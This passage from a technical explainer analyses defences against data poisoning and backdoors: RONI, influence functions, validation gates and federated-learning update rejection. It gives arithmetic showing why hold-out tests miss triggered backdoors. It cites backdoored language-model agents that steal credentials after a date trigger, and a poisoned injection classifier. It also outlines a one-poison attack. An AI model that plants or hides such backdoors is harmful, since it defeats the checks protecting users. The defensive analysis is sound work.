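A poisoned source can still pass the test if a second one hides it. Baracaldo and colleagues simulated a device A that shifts the boundary with poison and a device B that places wrongly labelled points between the shifted boundary and the true one. Leaving out A's data moved the boundary back towards the true one, but the model's predictions for B's points then counted as errors because their labels were wrong. Measured accuracy fell from 89% to 78%, so the test cleared A. The test did catch B, so the proposed remedy is to recheck every cleared source whenever another one fails. With 100 sources, this could raise the number of checks from about 100 to roughly 10,000.

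The records of where data came from have to be reliable, or an attacker could attribute poison to somebody else. A sensor can sign its readings using physical irregularities in its chip, and a tamper-proof store can keep the signatures. In other settings, an ordinary data field may be enough. For example, someone who misreports a credit card transaction cannot easily change the account it belongs to. But a genuine record does not make the data true. In the follow-up's main example, a factory releases a harmful chemical next to a real air-quality sensor on days when the air is expected to be good, so that a model will not associate the chemical with pollution. The method also assumes that the attacker controls only some of the sources, which is less safe when one person can open many accounts.

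Without source records, a defender can group items by similarity. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) clusters the training data on selected features, scores the clusters repeatedly and then removes or repairs the suspicious ones. The method needs no clean set and works with any classifier. In tests on backdoors whose poisoned items carry correct labels, it reduced attack success by up to 90% with as much as 5% of the data poisoned. An attacker cannot defeat it just by using more accounts, which is an advantage over grouping by provenance, but poison that resembles ordinary data closely enough would presumably end up in ordinary clusters.

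### Counting the retrainings

The 2008 procedure trains two filters in each of five repetitions, or ten per candidate and 100,000 for a data set of 10,000 emails. A defender who reuses the same base sets for every candidate needs only one baseline model per base set. With three base sets, as in 2010, the total is 3 + 3 × 10,000 = 30,003 models. The iterative variant multiplies this total by the number of thresholds.

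Neural networks take longer to train than SpamBayes, which can train on a hundred emails almost instantly. Suciu and colleagues did not apply RONI to their image classifier because it would have required training over 50,000 networks for each threshold. At one minute per network, that would take 35 days on one machine, and testing five thresholds would take almost six months. Repetitions would add more time. Two networks trained on the same data can differ because the software processes the items in a different order, so the defender needs to repeat the training to separate an item's effect from chance. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, count poor scaling among the general weaknesses of defences that remove suspicious data.

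Grouping the data by device greatly reduces the number of models to train. With ten devices, the defence trains one model on all the data and ten that each leave out one device, however many items each device supplied. The 20 calibration trials require up to 40 more models. Each model trains on nearly the full data set, so for a large network even 50 trainings may be too many.

### Influence functions and other shortcuts

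Without retraining, an influence function, a method from statistics, estimates the effect of removing an item. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) gives the usual reason for using it on neural networks, which is that retraining without each item in turn would take too much computation.

Take a model with parameters θ, trained on n items by minimising its average loss (a number that measures how wrong its outputs are). Now give one item z a little extra weight ε. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) gives the rate at which the best parameters change:

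dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, which points in the direction that would increase that loss fastest. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the training loss curves around the trained parameters. Removing z amounts to setting ε to −1/n. If L is the average loss on the hold-out set, then

change in L when z is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇Lᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

A negative value means the model would do better without z. The defender trains once, calculates ∇Lᵀ H⁻¹ once, and needs only a gradient and a multiplication for each item. The estimate also uses the loss instead of a count of errors, so it can detect effects too small to change any predicted label.

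The approximation is good when one item has little effect on the model and poorer when it has a large effect, which may be the case that matters most to a defender. For example, suppose a model with one parameter has to find the number closest to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with half the squared distance as the loss. The answer is the mean, 4, and H is 1. Retraining without the 10 gives 2.5, a shift of −1.5, while the formula predicts a shift of (4 − 10) ÷ 5 = −1.2. If the 10 were one of 100 numbers with the same mean, the true shift would be −0.0606 and the prediction −0.0600.

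Neural networks also break the assumptions behind the influence function formula. The derivation in *Under the Influence* (2026) assumes that training has reached the true minimum of the loss. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) notes that the Hessian of a neural network has no inverse, so researchers use an approximation. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the estimate can fail when retraining would move the parameters far, though it remains a useful diagnostic. *Detectability without Interference* says recent improvements have made influence functions efficient enough to use at scale, but *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* says even the approximations require a lot of computation.

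For groups of items, *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) adds up a more accurate estimate for each member, called a Newton step. This step uses the curvature calculated without that item, and in the example with five numbers it gives exactly −1.5.

None of this changes what the hold-out set contains. In a linear model, if no hold-out input contains the trigger, the hold-out loss does not depend on the trigger's weight, so ∇L is zero for that weight. The influence score can then detect the poison only through its effects on other weights.

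Combining RONI with a faster filter can also save time. In *Detection and Mitigation of Data Poisoning in Machine Learning Classifiers*, a bachelor's thesis at Brno University of Technology, Špác (2026) does this for support vector machines that classify malware. The combined method, L2-RONI, uses a filter called L2, a name that usually refers to discarding points far from the centre of their class. Špác tested it on two malware data sets, Drebin-215 and LAMDA, against a backdoor and two attacks that flip labels, one at random and one starting with the furthest points. The thesis reports that L2-RONI combines the speed of L2 with the accuracy of RONI and works well against furthest-first flipping even at higher poisoning rates. Its abstract makes no similar claim for the backdoor and gives no figures for it. If L2-RONI does stop some backdoors, the distance filter is more likely to be the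 reason, because it can reject a poisoned item that looks unusual but has no measurable effect on accuracy.

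## Screening a finished model or a model update on held-out data

A defender can apply a validation gate to a model that somebody else trained, or to each new version of a model that keeps learning. The gate needs far less computation than RONI because it involves no extra training. However, it measures the combined effect of all the training data, so a poor score does not show which items caused it.

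### Setting up the gate

For a spam filter that retrains every week, the procedure could be as follows:

1. Choose a reference model, such as the last version that passed a careful check.
2. Set a tolerance before seeing any results, for example a loss of 5 correct labels per 1,000 hold-out messages.
3. Run the reference and the candidate on the same hold-out messages, and record for each message which of the two labels it correctly.
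4. Accept the candidate if its loss is within the tolerance, and reject it if the loss is clearly larger.
5. Investigate if the loss is close to the limit, or if the models disagree on many messages despite similar totals.

If each accepted model becomes the reference for the next, small losses can add up. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, an attacker could lower the filter's accuracy by five points over ten weekly updates, each of which passes the gate. Comparing each candidate with an older, fixed version as well would catch this, although that version will go out of date as the mail changes.

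Some developers keep the best-scoring model from a training run. This helps little if the attacker can influence every candidate. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* tested this approach on a network that recognises handwritten digits, and the attacks still raised the error rate by between 83% and 590% of its normal value, depending on how the server combined the participants' models. Reverting to an earlier model whenever the training error jumps would not have worked either, because the training error kept falling during the attack.

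### Comparing the models message by message

Suppose the reference labels 950 of 1,000 hold-out messages correctly and the candidate labels 940 correctly. Step 3 gives a fuller picture:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference right | 938 | 12 |
| Reference wrong | 2 | 48 |

If the defender had scored the two models on separate samples of 1,000 messages, the gap of one percentage point would be weak evidence that one model was better. Two equally good filters would differ by that much about a third of the time, because one sample would happen to contain more difficult messages. When both models label the same messages, a difficult sample lowers both scores, so it has little effect on the gap between them.

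What remains is the 14 messages on which only one model is right. If the models were equally good, each of these messages would be as likely to favour one as the other, like 14 tosses of a coin. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 happens only about 1.3% of the time, so the candidate is probably worse. Statisticians call this McNemar's test. (How small a loss such a test can detect depends on the size of the hold-out set, which is a separate calculation.)

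RONI also tests both filters on the same validation messages, but it keeps only the difference in their error counts, which is 10 here. That difference is strong evidence that one filter is more accurate if the two disagree on 14 messages, but weak evidence if they disagree on 200.

The defender can also read the messages on which the models disagree. If all 12 newly misclassified messages come from one contractor, somebody may have run a focused attack. The candidate may also misclassify 30 messages that the reference got right and correctly classify 30 that the reference got wrong. Their accuracy is then the same, but 60 changed labels may be a lot for one week's retraining. However, a triggered backdoor may not cause any disagreements on the held-out messages.

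### Rejecting updates in federated learning

In each round of federated learning, the server sends the current global model to some of the participants, who train it further and return local models for the server to combine into the next global model. The server never sees the training data, so it cannot apply RONI to individual items. Attackers also have more freedom than in ordinary data poisoning, because they can skip training and return any parameters they choose.

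*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* calls its version of RONI Error Rate based Rejection (ERR). The server holds a small validation set and does the following in each round:

1. Combine all the local models into a global model A.
2. Combine all of them except local model i into a global model Bᵢ.
3. Calculate the impact of local model i, which is the error rate of A minus the error rate of Bᵢ on the validation set.
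4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every local model.
5. Discard the c local models with the largest impact, where c is the greatest number of participants the attacker could control.
6. Combine the rest into the new global model.

Loss Function based Rejection (LFR) is the same except that step 3 uses the loss instead of the error rate. A third version, Union, discards every local model that either method would discard.

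ERR and LFR work like RONI, but they test a local model instead of an email and combine models instead of training one. Checking 100 participants takes 101 combinations, which are quick, and no retraining. The other participants' models take the place of RONI's base set, and some of them may be malicious. Unlike RONI, ERR and LFR have no threshold. They always discard c models, so in a round without an attack they discard c honest ones.

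In the experiment, 100 participants, 20 of them malicious, trained a simple classifier for handwritten digits. The validation set contained 100 images. The attackers knew only the data and models on their own devices, and they sent local models designed to make the global model wrong as often as possible. The server combined the local models with one of three rules meant to limit the influence of malicious participants. Krum picks the local model that is most similar to its neighbours. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest, and the median takes the middle value of each parameter. The table gives the error rates on test data for attacks designed against two of these rules.

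| Combining rule | Rejection | No attack | Attack designed for Krum | Attack designed for trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | None | 14% | 72% | 13% |
| Krum | ERR | 14% | 62% | 13% |
| Krum | LFR | 14% | 58% | 14% |
| Krum | Union | 14% | 48% | 14% |
| Trimmed mean | None | 12% | 15% | 23% |
| Trimmed mean | ERR | 12% | 17% | 21% |
| Trimmed mean | LFR | 12% | 18% | 12% |
| Trimmed mean | Union | 12% | 18% | 12% |
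| Median | None | 13% | 17% | 19% |
| Median | ERR | 13% | 21% | 25% |
| Median | LFR | 13% | 20% | 13% |
| Median | Union | 13% | 19% | 14% |

LFR completely undid the damage of the trimmed-mean attack, while ERR hardly helped and made things worse with the median. The small validation set is probably part of the reason. With 100 images, the error rate moves in steps of one percentage point, and leaving out one participant in 100 will often change the loss without changing a single answer.

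No defence worked well against the Krum attack when the server used Krum. Krum picks only one local model, so leaving out any other model usually changes nothing. If the attackers send nearly identical models, leaving out the chosen one may cause Krum to pick another of them, so none has much measured impact. In several cases rejection raised the error rate, which the paper attributes to the removal of honest models. The paper also warns that both methods, like RONI itself, can slow down learning from new data.

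### Honest participants with unusual data

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, tested RONI on participants whose data differed as much as possible. Each of the ten honest participants held images of only one digit. The attacker added five fake participants, known as sybils, who held images of the digit 1 labelled as 7. For 3,000 rounds, the server scored every update on 10,000 validation images, split equally among the ten digits.

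Every participant except the honest one with data for the digit 1 received a negative score in every round, so RONI would have rejected the five sybils and nine of the ten honest participants.

The honest updates look harmful because each one helps the model only in combination with the others. A participant who holds only 4s will push the model towards answering "4". Suppose this raises accuracy on 4s by five percentage points and lowers it by one point on each of the other nine digits. Average accuracy then falls by 0.4 points, so the update appears harmful. When the server averages it with updates from the holders of the other digits, the errors largely cancel out and the model improves. The holder of the digit 1 probably scored well because its update repaired the damage done by the sybils.

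Fung and colleagues also suggest that RONI could miss this attack because it has so little effect on accuracy for the other digits. With two sybils, accuracy on the digit 1 fell from 96.5% to zero, while accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. But if the ten digits are equally common, overall accuracy would fall from about 91% to 80%, which an ordinary accuracy check on the finished model should catch. An attack on one class out of a thousand would be much harder to notice. Fung and colleagues' own defence, FoolsGold, needs no validation data. It reduces the influence of participants whose updates are too similar over many rounds, assuming that sybils share a goal and honest participants have different data.

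Defences other than RONI also raise false alarms. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the closest comparably effective backdoor defence wrongly flagged 31–32% of honest participants when their data differed, against less than 10% for its own method. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) points out that in federated learning between hospitals, expelling an honest hospital also deprives the model of everything it could have learned from that hospital's patients. Its method permanently removes participants only for provable misconduct, and suspends those whose updates look statistically odd.

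A better validation set helps up to a point. *Federated Behavioural Planes* (2024) found that error-based scores are unfair to a participant whose kind of data is missing from the server's validation set. *VARS-FL* (2026) found that class proportions made little difference when it compared a set of 110,407 samples that followed the natural class frequencies with one of 2,250 samples, 150 from each of 15 classes. Both sets contained every class, so this result is compatible with the first. *VARS-FL* used the scores to choose useful participants and had no attackers to detect.

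### Checking each class separately

A gate that compares accuracy class by class would have detected the collapse on the digit 1 in the FoolsGold experiment. *FedVal* (2023) applies this approach to federated learning by having the server score each participant label by label on a balanced validation set.

*Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings* (Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González, 2019) describes a per-class rule for screening single training items in online learning, where the model updates continuously as data arrive. Before training on a new item, the defender checks the probability that the current model gives to the item's label, and discards the item if that probability is below a threshold β. Each class has its own check, because an attack on one class may barely change the total error.

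They tested this on an attack meant to make the classifier confuse handwritten 6s and 9s, with poison making up 10% of the incoming data. Without a defence, the error between the two digits rose from 12% to 25%, while overall error changed much less. With β set to 0.1, the rule completely prevented the damage and did not harm the classifier when there was no attack. A higher threshold would stop more poison, but would also make it harder for the model to adapt to real changes in the data.

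The rule was inspired by RONI but does not measure hold-out performance, which could be an advantage against some backdoors. If an attacker adds a trigger to a picture of a stop sign and labels it as a speed limit, a clean model should assign that label a very low probability, and the rule would discard the picture. The rule would not discard poison with plausible labels, and it offers less protection once the model has learned the backdoor. Collinge and colleagues did not test it on backdoors.

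Loss can again reveal more than accuracy when measured on each class. In *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023), participants measure how much each proposed model changes the loss on each class compared with the previous global model. The server ranks the proposals by their worst result on any class and keeps the better half. In a test in which attackers mislabelled one class, using accuracy instead of loss let through 26% of the malicious models, compared with none when using loss. Ranking by the average over classes instead of the worst class reduced accuracy on the attacked class from 84% to 73%.

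FLShield also stopped a triggered backdoor, even though it used only clean validation data. In a test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, several attackers each contributed part of the trigger. FLShield reduced the attack success rate from 66% without a defence to under 2%, while clean accuracy stayed about the same.

This is evidence that clean data can sometimes reveal a backdoor. Kabir and colleagues attribute this to poisoned images replacing clean ones in each training batch, so that the attackers' models improve less on the ordinary task than honest models do. When the attackers used little enough poison to pass the check, the model did not learn the backdoor even without a defence. But the comparison requires honest models from the same round, which a buyer who receives one finished model does not have. An attacker with more clean data or training time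 might also make up the lost improvement.

The method mixes each update with similar ones before scoring it, because a model trained on one participant's data generalises poorly. By default, the original update contributes only a quarter of the mixture. The defence failed without mixing. The server also has to discard suspicious reports from the participants who do the checking. When malicious checkers falsified their results, accuracy on the attacked class was 83% if the server filtered the reports and 16% if it did not.

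### BaFFLe

The server cannot inspect individual updates if participants use secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the combined result to protect their privacy. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, therefore check the new global model, using the participants' own data:

1. The server sends the new model and a series of recently accepted ones to ten randomly chosen participants.
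2. For each class, a participant measures how often each model misses members of the class, and how often it wrongly assigns other inputs to it.
3. The participant calculates how these error rates change from one model to the next. With ten classes, each change consists of 20 numbers.
4. If the latest change is more of an outlier than recent changes were, the participant votes to reject the model.
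5. If enough participants vote to reject (five by default), the server discards the round and goes back to the previous model.

Error rates always vary a little between rounds, and the amount of variation depends on each participant's data. Each participant therefore compares the model with its own past results.

Andreina and colleagues tested two attacks in which a single malicious participant tries to replace the global model with a poisoned one. On CIFAR-10, the attacker wanted the model to classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, the attacker wanted it to misclassify one entire class. This second attack has no trigger, so it is a targeted attack, although the researchers call both attacks backdoors. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 when the participants held 90% of the data and the server held the other 10%. Each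 cell gives the share of clean models rejected, followed by the share of poisoned models accepted.

| Number of earlier changes | Participants vote | Server checks alone | Participants and server vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% / 10% | 19% / 0% | 2.1% / 0% |
| 20 | 2.1% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 2.9% / 0% |
| 30 | 0% / 60% | 16% / 0% | 0% / 10% |

With a history of 20 changes, BaFFLe caught every poisoned model in this test and rejected few clean ones. But the length of the history has a large effect. On FEMNIST, BaFFLe missed every attack with a history of 10 and none with a history of 20. A defender who has not seen the attack would find it hard to choose a length. Each run also contained only three poisoned updates, so the perfect scores are based on few attacks.

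The checkers had no cars with striped backgrounds in their data. BaFFLe detected the backdoor through its side effects, since training the model to classify some cars as birds also changed its errors on ordinary images. Andreina and colleagues also tried an attacker who adjusts the poisoned model until it passes the same test on the attacker's own data. The server alone missed a third of these attacks in two of the three ways of dividing the data, but the participants and server together missed none. The attacker could not see the participants' data, so they could not remove side effects that appeared only there.

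A backdoor without such side effects should pass the test. Andreina and colleagues designed it for semantic backdoors, whose trigger is a natural feature such as a striped background, and only conjecture that other versions of the test could catch other kinds of backdoor. A backdoor triggered by a small pattern of pixels that never occurs in ordinary pictures is less likely to change the model's answers on those pictures.

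In *CrowdGuard*, Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) object that BaFFLe assumes a backdoor will change the predicted class of ordinary inputs, which an attacker will try to avoid. In their test on CIFAR-10, the attacker trained the poisoned model to stay close to normal behaviour, and the backdoor reached an attack success rate of 80% despite BaFFLe. They were comparing BaFFLe with their own defence and used a less fully trained model, which may have put BaFFLe at a disadvantage. Still, their result shows that BaFFLe's high detection rates do not carry over to every attack. Their defence also uses clean data but examines the network's internal layers as well as its final outputs.

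Discarding whole rounds also lets attackers slow training. If 5% of participants are malicious and the server selects ten at random each round, about 40% of rounds will include at least one attacker. Attackers who send obviously poisoned updates whenever they are selected could waste all of those rounds. Kabir and colleagues raise this objection to checking only the global model. The alternative of checking each local model is incompatible with secure aggregation.

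### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Published results for federated defences may be too optimistic. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 papers and identified six common pitfalls in testing these defences. They re-evaluated three defences and found that the pitfalls had led to wrong conclusions about robustness. *BackFed* (2025) provides a shared set of backdoor tests for images and text, because differences in experimental set-up had made fair comparisons difficult.

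Abed and colleagues criticise two systems in which participants vote on updates after measuring accuracy on private data. Nobody else can check these votes, so a dishonest participant can vote against a rival's good update. Their replacement compares the size and direction of the updates and publishes the figures behind each vote. On medical images, its precision in detecting bad updates was 49% higher than that of the better of the two systems when participants' data differed, and it took 92% less time than the system that retrains models to check updates. All five poisoning attacks in this test were broad, so the results do not show how either approach handles a trigger.

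*When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026) tested triggers on systems that detect network intrusions. In its RepGuard method, the server holds at least 1,024 trusted samples and scores participants on their accuracy on these samples and on how closely their models resemble one trained on trusted data. Two of the ten participants were malicious and combined a broad attack with a backdoor that made intrusions look harmless.

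On the main data set, RepGuard raised the model's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight, from 0.30 to 0.68. The attack success rate was 95% without a defence and 97% with RepGuard. RepGuard removed most of the broad damage but left the backdoor in place, so a server that checked only the hold-out score would have measured a large improvement.

The backdoor also defeated every defence on a second data set, but on a third the defences reduced attack success from almost 100% to between 40% and 59%. Attack success depended on the size of the trigger too. When the trigger changed a few traffic measurements only slightly, attack success was 40% without a defence and 10% with RepGuard. When the change was four times as large, attack success was close to 100% with or without RepGuard. A small trigger looks more like ordinary traffic, so learning it probably disturbs the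 model's behaviour on clean data, whereas the model can learn a large trigger separately.

Tusar and Sazid repeated each experiment six times with different random seeds, but some results still varied widely. In an earlier pilot with three repetitions, their method had appeared to have a much larger advantage on the third data set, but that advantage disappeared with six. They also gave the server the attacker's exact trigger to add to its trusted samples. In a milder version of the attack, this lowered attack success from 49% to 12%, though a real defender would not normally know the trigger.

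## Calculating the smallest failure these tests can detect

An ordinary hold-out set contains few triggered inputs or none, and simple arithmetic shows how much a test can miss as a result.

### The share of inputs with the trigger

Let p be the share of the hold-out set that carries the trigger. If a defender compares a backdoored model with a matched clean control, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × change on inputs without the trigger + p × change on inputs with the trigger

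The two spam filters compared in the first section were equally accurate on messages without the trigger, so the first term is zero. With the trigger added, the clean control let 4% of spam into the inbox and the backdoored filter let in 98%, so the backdoored filter's accuracy was 94 percentage points lower. The results below assume that all the triggered messages in the hold-out set are spam.

| Share of the hold-out set with the trigger | Change in measured accuracy |
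|---|---|
| 10% | −9.4 points |
| 1% | −0.94 points |
| 0.1% | −0.094 points |
| None | 0 |

If half the triggered messages are legitimate, the changes are half as large, because the backdoor causes no error when it sends a legitimate message to the inbox.

When p is zero, the second term is also zero, however reliable the backdoor is. Testing another million messages without the trigger would give a more precise estimate of the first term but no information about the second.

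A trigger can also be absent from today's data and common later. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents (language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands) to steal the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. In a hold-out set with earlier dates, p is 0, but it becomes 1 for every user on 1 January 2026. Even a test with the right date could miss the theft if it checked only for the command the user wanted, because the agents also issued that command in 95–97% of cases when the backdoor fired.

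The first term is not always zero. FLShield and BaFFLe, described in the previous section, caught some backdoors through their side effects on clean inputs. Pallakonda and colleagues found a stronger side effect when poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones. Of the 27 models that learned the backdoor from such data, only 7 produced the malicious command on 2% or less of untriggered requests, compared with 31 of 36 when the benign examples were at least as numerous. An attacker who poisons a small part of somebody else's data will rarely cause this stronger side effect.

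A gain in the first term can also offset a loss in the second. Suppose a new version of the filter is half a point more accurate on clean mail because it has trained on more of it, and 0.5% of the hold-out set is triggered spam. The backdoor lowers overall accuracy by 0.47 points, but the improvement on clean mail raises it by almost 0.50, so the new version scores slightly higher than the old one.

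### Differences that could be chance

Two models trained on the same clean data will usually disagree on some inputs. Suppose the hold-out set has 10,000 items, and on 200 of them (2%) one model is right and the other is wrong. If the models are equally good, the difference between their numbers of correct answers behaves like heads minus tails in 200 coin tosses, as in McNemar's test. Its standard deviation is √200 ≈ 14.1 items, so 95% of the time it will be within 1.96 × 14.1 ≈ 28 items of zero. A difference under about 0.28 percentage points is therefore indistinguishable from chance.

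If a backdoor always works and the clean model would get every triggered item right, each triggered item adds one error. The hold-out set would need to contain about 28 triggered items, or 1 in 360, for the backdoor to reach that limit. Even then the defender would miss it about half the time, since chance is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to enlarge it. Catching it four times out of five takes about 40 triggered items, or 1 in 250.

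For n items and a disagreement rate d, the limit is about 1.96 × √(d/n). The table keeps d at 2%.

| Items in the hold-out set | Smallest difference beyond chance | Triggered items needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.88 points | 9, or 1 in 110 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 points | 28, or 1 in 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.088 points | 88, or 1 in 1,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.028 points | 277, or 1 in 3,600 |

A hundred times as much data makes the test only ten times as sensitive. The larger sets also look better in this table than they would in practice, because two clean retrainings can differ slightly in their true accuracy, and a very large hold-out set will detect that harmless difference too. The defender then needs several clean controls to measure how much retraining alone changes the score.

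If the trigger occurs naturally in one input in a million, the chance that N random inputs all lack it is (1 − 0.000001)^N, which falls to 5% when N is about 3 million. The defender therefore needs about that many random inputs for a 95% chance of including even one with the trigger, and that one would change the score by a single answer. According to the formula, the hold-out set would need about 77 billion items for the backdoor to move accuracy beyond the chance limit.

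RONI's validation samples are much smaller. If one message in 1,000 carries the trigger, a sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including at least one such message, and five samples together have a 22% chance.

These calculations apply to randomly sampled test inputs. A defender who suspects a particular trigger can add it to the test inputs and make p as large as needed.

### The effect of one item

Testing one training item at a time can fail even if every hold-out input carries the trigger. Let f(m) be the attack success rate after training with m poison items. If the attacker has planted M items, their combined harm is f(M) − f(0), but RONI adds one candidate to a small clean base set, so it measures f(1) − f(0).

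The alternative is to remove one item from the full training set. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) defines the leave-one-out effect as the change in the model's loss on a given test input when one item is removed, and traces the idea to 1982. Measuring it for n items requires training n + 1 models. If we measure attack success instead of loss, the effect for a poison item is f(M) − f(M − 1), where f(M) is the attack success with M poison items.

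Suppose M is 250. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 poison items were enough for the backdoor to work and 100 were not. They tested no number in between, so assume for the arithmetic that the backdoor always works with 150 or more poison items and never with fewer.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effect measured by RONI | f(1) − f(0) | 0 |
| Leave-one-out effect | f(250) − f(249) | 0 |
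| Harm done by the attack | f(250) − f(0) | 100 points |

The backdoor needs at least 150 of the 250 poison items to work, so each item looks harmless when the defender tests it alone. Adding one item leaves the set 149 short, and removing one leaves 249, which is still enough. The defender would have to remove at least 101 items to disable the backdoor. Removing a whole source at once, as in the provenance method, would therefore reveal the backdoor on triggered inputs only if that source had supplied at least 101 of the items.

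The argument also holds if attack success rises gradually. The effects of adding the items one at a time must sum to f(M) − f(0), which is at most 100 points, so with 250 items the average effect is at most 0.4 points of attack success. If 1% of the hold-out set carries the trigger, that is 0.004 points of accuracy. An individual item has a larger effect only where the curve is steep, and RONI measures only the start of the curve, while leave-one-out measures only the end.

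### Measured curves

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured a curve of this kind for a small language model with an adapter, a set of added weights that fits the model to one task. The task was to label prompts as harmless or as "injections", which are attempts to slip instructions to an AI system. Lelle added between 0 and 50 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones. Each poisoned example was an injection that began with a citation of a particular internet standard and was labelled "benign". The figures for 15 to 23 poisoned examples are averages of three runs, and the others come from single runs.

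| Poison items | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 5 | 0% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 15 | 31% |
| 19 | 56% |
| 20 | 73% |
| 21 | 79% |
| 22 | 69% |
| 23 | 92% |
| 25 | 100% |
| 50 | 100% |

The curve is flat up to 10 poison items and again from 25. An attacker who plants 50 has about twice as many as the backdoor needs, so removing one should make no difference. If the attacker plants only 20, removing one could matter more, because attack success rises by 17 points between 19 and 20. But that rise is less than twice its standard error, and attack success also falls by 10 points between 21 and 22, which is hard to explain except by chance. Where the curve steepens also depends on the model. In a larger model of the same family, 5 poison items gave 58% attack success, and 15 were enough for the backdoor to work almost every time.

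Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to their results. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on n examples of which m were poisoned, the formula is

f(m) = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^m)

With n = 10,000, the first poison item adds 0.02 percentage points of attack success. The effect per item peaks at just under 5 points around the fifteenth item and falls to 0.07 points by the fiftieth. Total attack success is then about 86%. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas might fit equally well. The estimate for the first item is also far smaller than the average error of the fit, so it is best read as close to zero.

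Experiments that remove training data give similar evidence. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) poisoned 50 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and retrained the model on random subsets. For a triggered test image, the score of the attacker's label did not change when they removed up to half of the training set, even though removing half would take out 25 of the 50 poison images on average. The score fell only when between 10% and 50% of the data remained. They conclude that each training item has a leave-one-out effect close to zero.

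Some curves rise more gradually. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) reports that attack success on a hate-speech data set rose from 0 to 60% as the poisoned share of the data went from 0.5% to 10%. On film reviews, it was already close to 100% with 1–2% poisoned. When a curve has no flat section, each added poisoned text has some effect, but a gradual rise means that effect is small. If the hate-speech set had 10,000 texts, the rise would take 950 more poisoned texts, each adding about 0.06 percentage points on average.

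### Why a smaller base set may not help

A small base set gives one item a large share of the training data, but this helps the test only if the item's effect depends on that share. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poison items mattered far more than their share. Pallakonda and colleagues found the same in 161 training runs that varied the amounts of poisoned and benign data separately. They counted a backdoor as installed when it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when those examples made up almost half of the data, and installation became common at about 1,000. If other networks behave like this, a single poison item will fail to install the backdoor, however small the base set is.

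Random variation between training runs also makes the steep part of the curve hard to use. Near their threshold, Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same data mixture with different random seeds. The final training losses were within 0.007 of one another, but attack success ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A defender who retrained once without a suspect item could therefore see a large change in attack success that removing the item did not cause.

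Repeating the training would average this out. With 22 poison items, Lelle's runs had a standard deviation of about 20 points. At that level of variation, to detect a 5-point effect from a single item four times out of five, a defender would need about 250 trainings with the item and another 250 without it, as well as triggered inputs to test on.

### Models that one item can change

One poison item has a visible effect in a word-count filter. In the earlier SpamBayes example, poison labelled "legitimate" lowers the score of a spam message containing the two trigger words. The table extends that example to as many as ten poison items and leaves out the small side effect on other words.

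| Poison items in training | Score of the triggered spam message |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.53 |

The first item alone causes about a third of the score change that all ten cause. This makes the message "unsure", so RONI could detect the item if some of the validation spam contained the trigger. Even then, leave-one-out would do worse, because removing one of the ten items changes the score by only about 0.01.

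*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned item can be enough to backdoor linear models and also a common type of simple neural network. The attacker knows the size of the training set, some details of the training method and how large the inputs can be, but none of the training examples.

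For a linear classifier, the attack works roughly as follows:

1. The attacker picks a random direction in the space of inputs. If the inputs have many features, this direction is nearly perpendicular to all the clean examples.
2. The attacker adds one training item a long way out in that direction, with the label they want.
3. To fit this item, training has to give the direction some weight, because the clean examples contribute almost nothing along it.
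4. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of the poison item to any input, which pushes the output towards the chosen label.

In this case f(1) is already close to 100%, so the problem of the missing 149 items does not arise, but RONI can still find no difference in accuracy. Peinemann and colleagues prove that if the clean data do not vary at all in the chosen direction, the poisoned and clean linear models give identical outputs on clean inputs. The accuracy difference is therefore zero on any hold-out set without the trigger.

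In tests on seven data sets, including a spam collection, the attack reached 100% success with no observable loss on clean data. The poison item may look very unusual, though, because the length that guarantees success grows with the size of the training set. Much shorter items worked in the tests, but Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether an outlier filter would catch the poison item.

### Backdoors that no efficient querying can find

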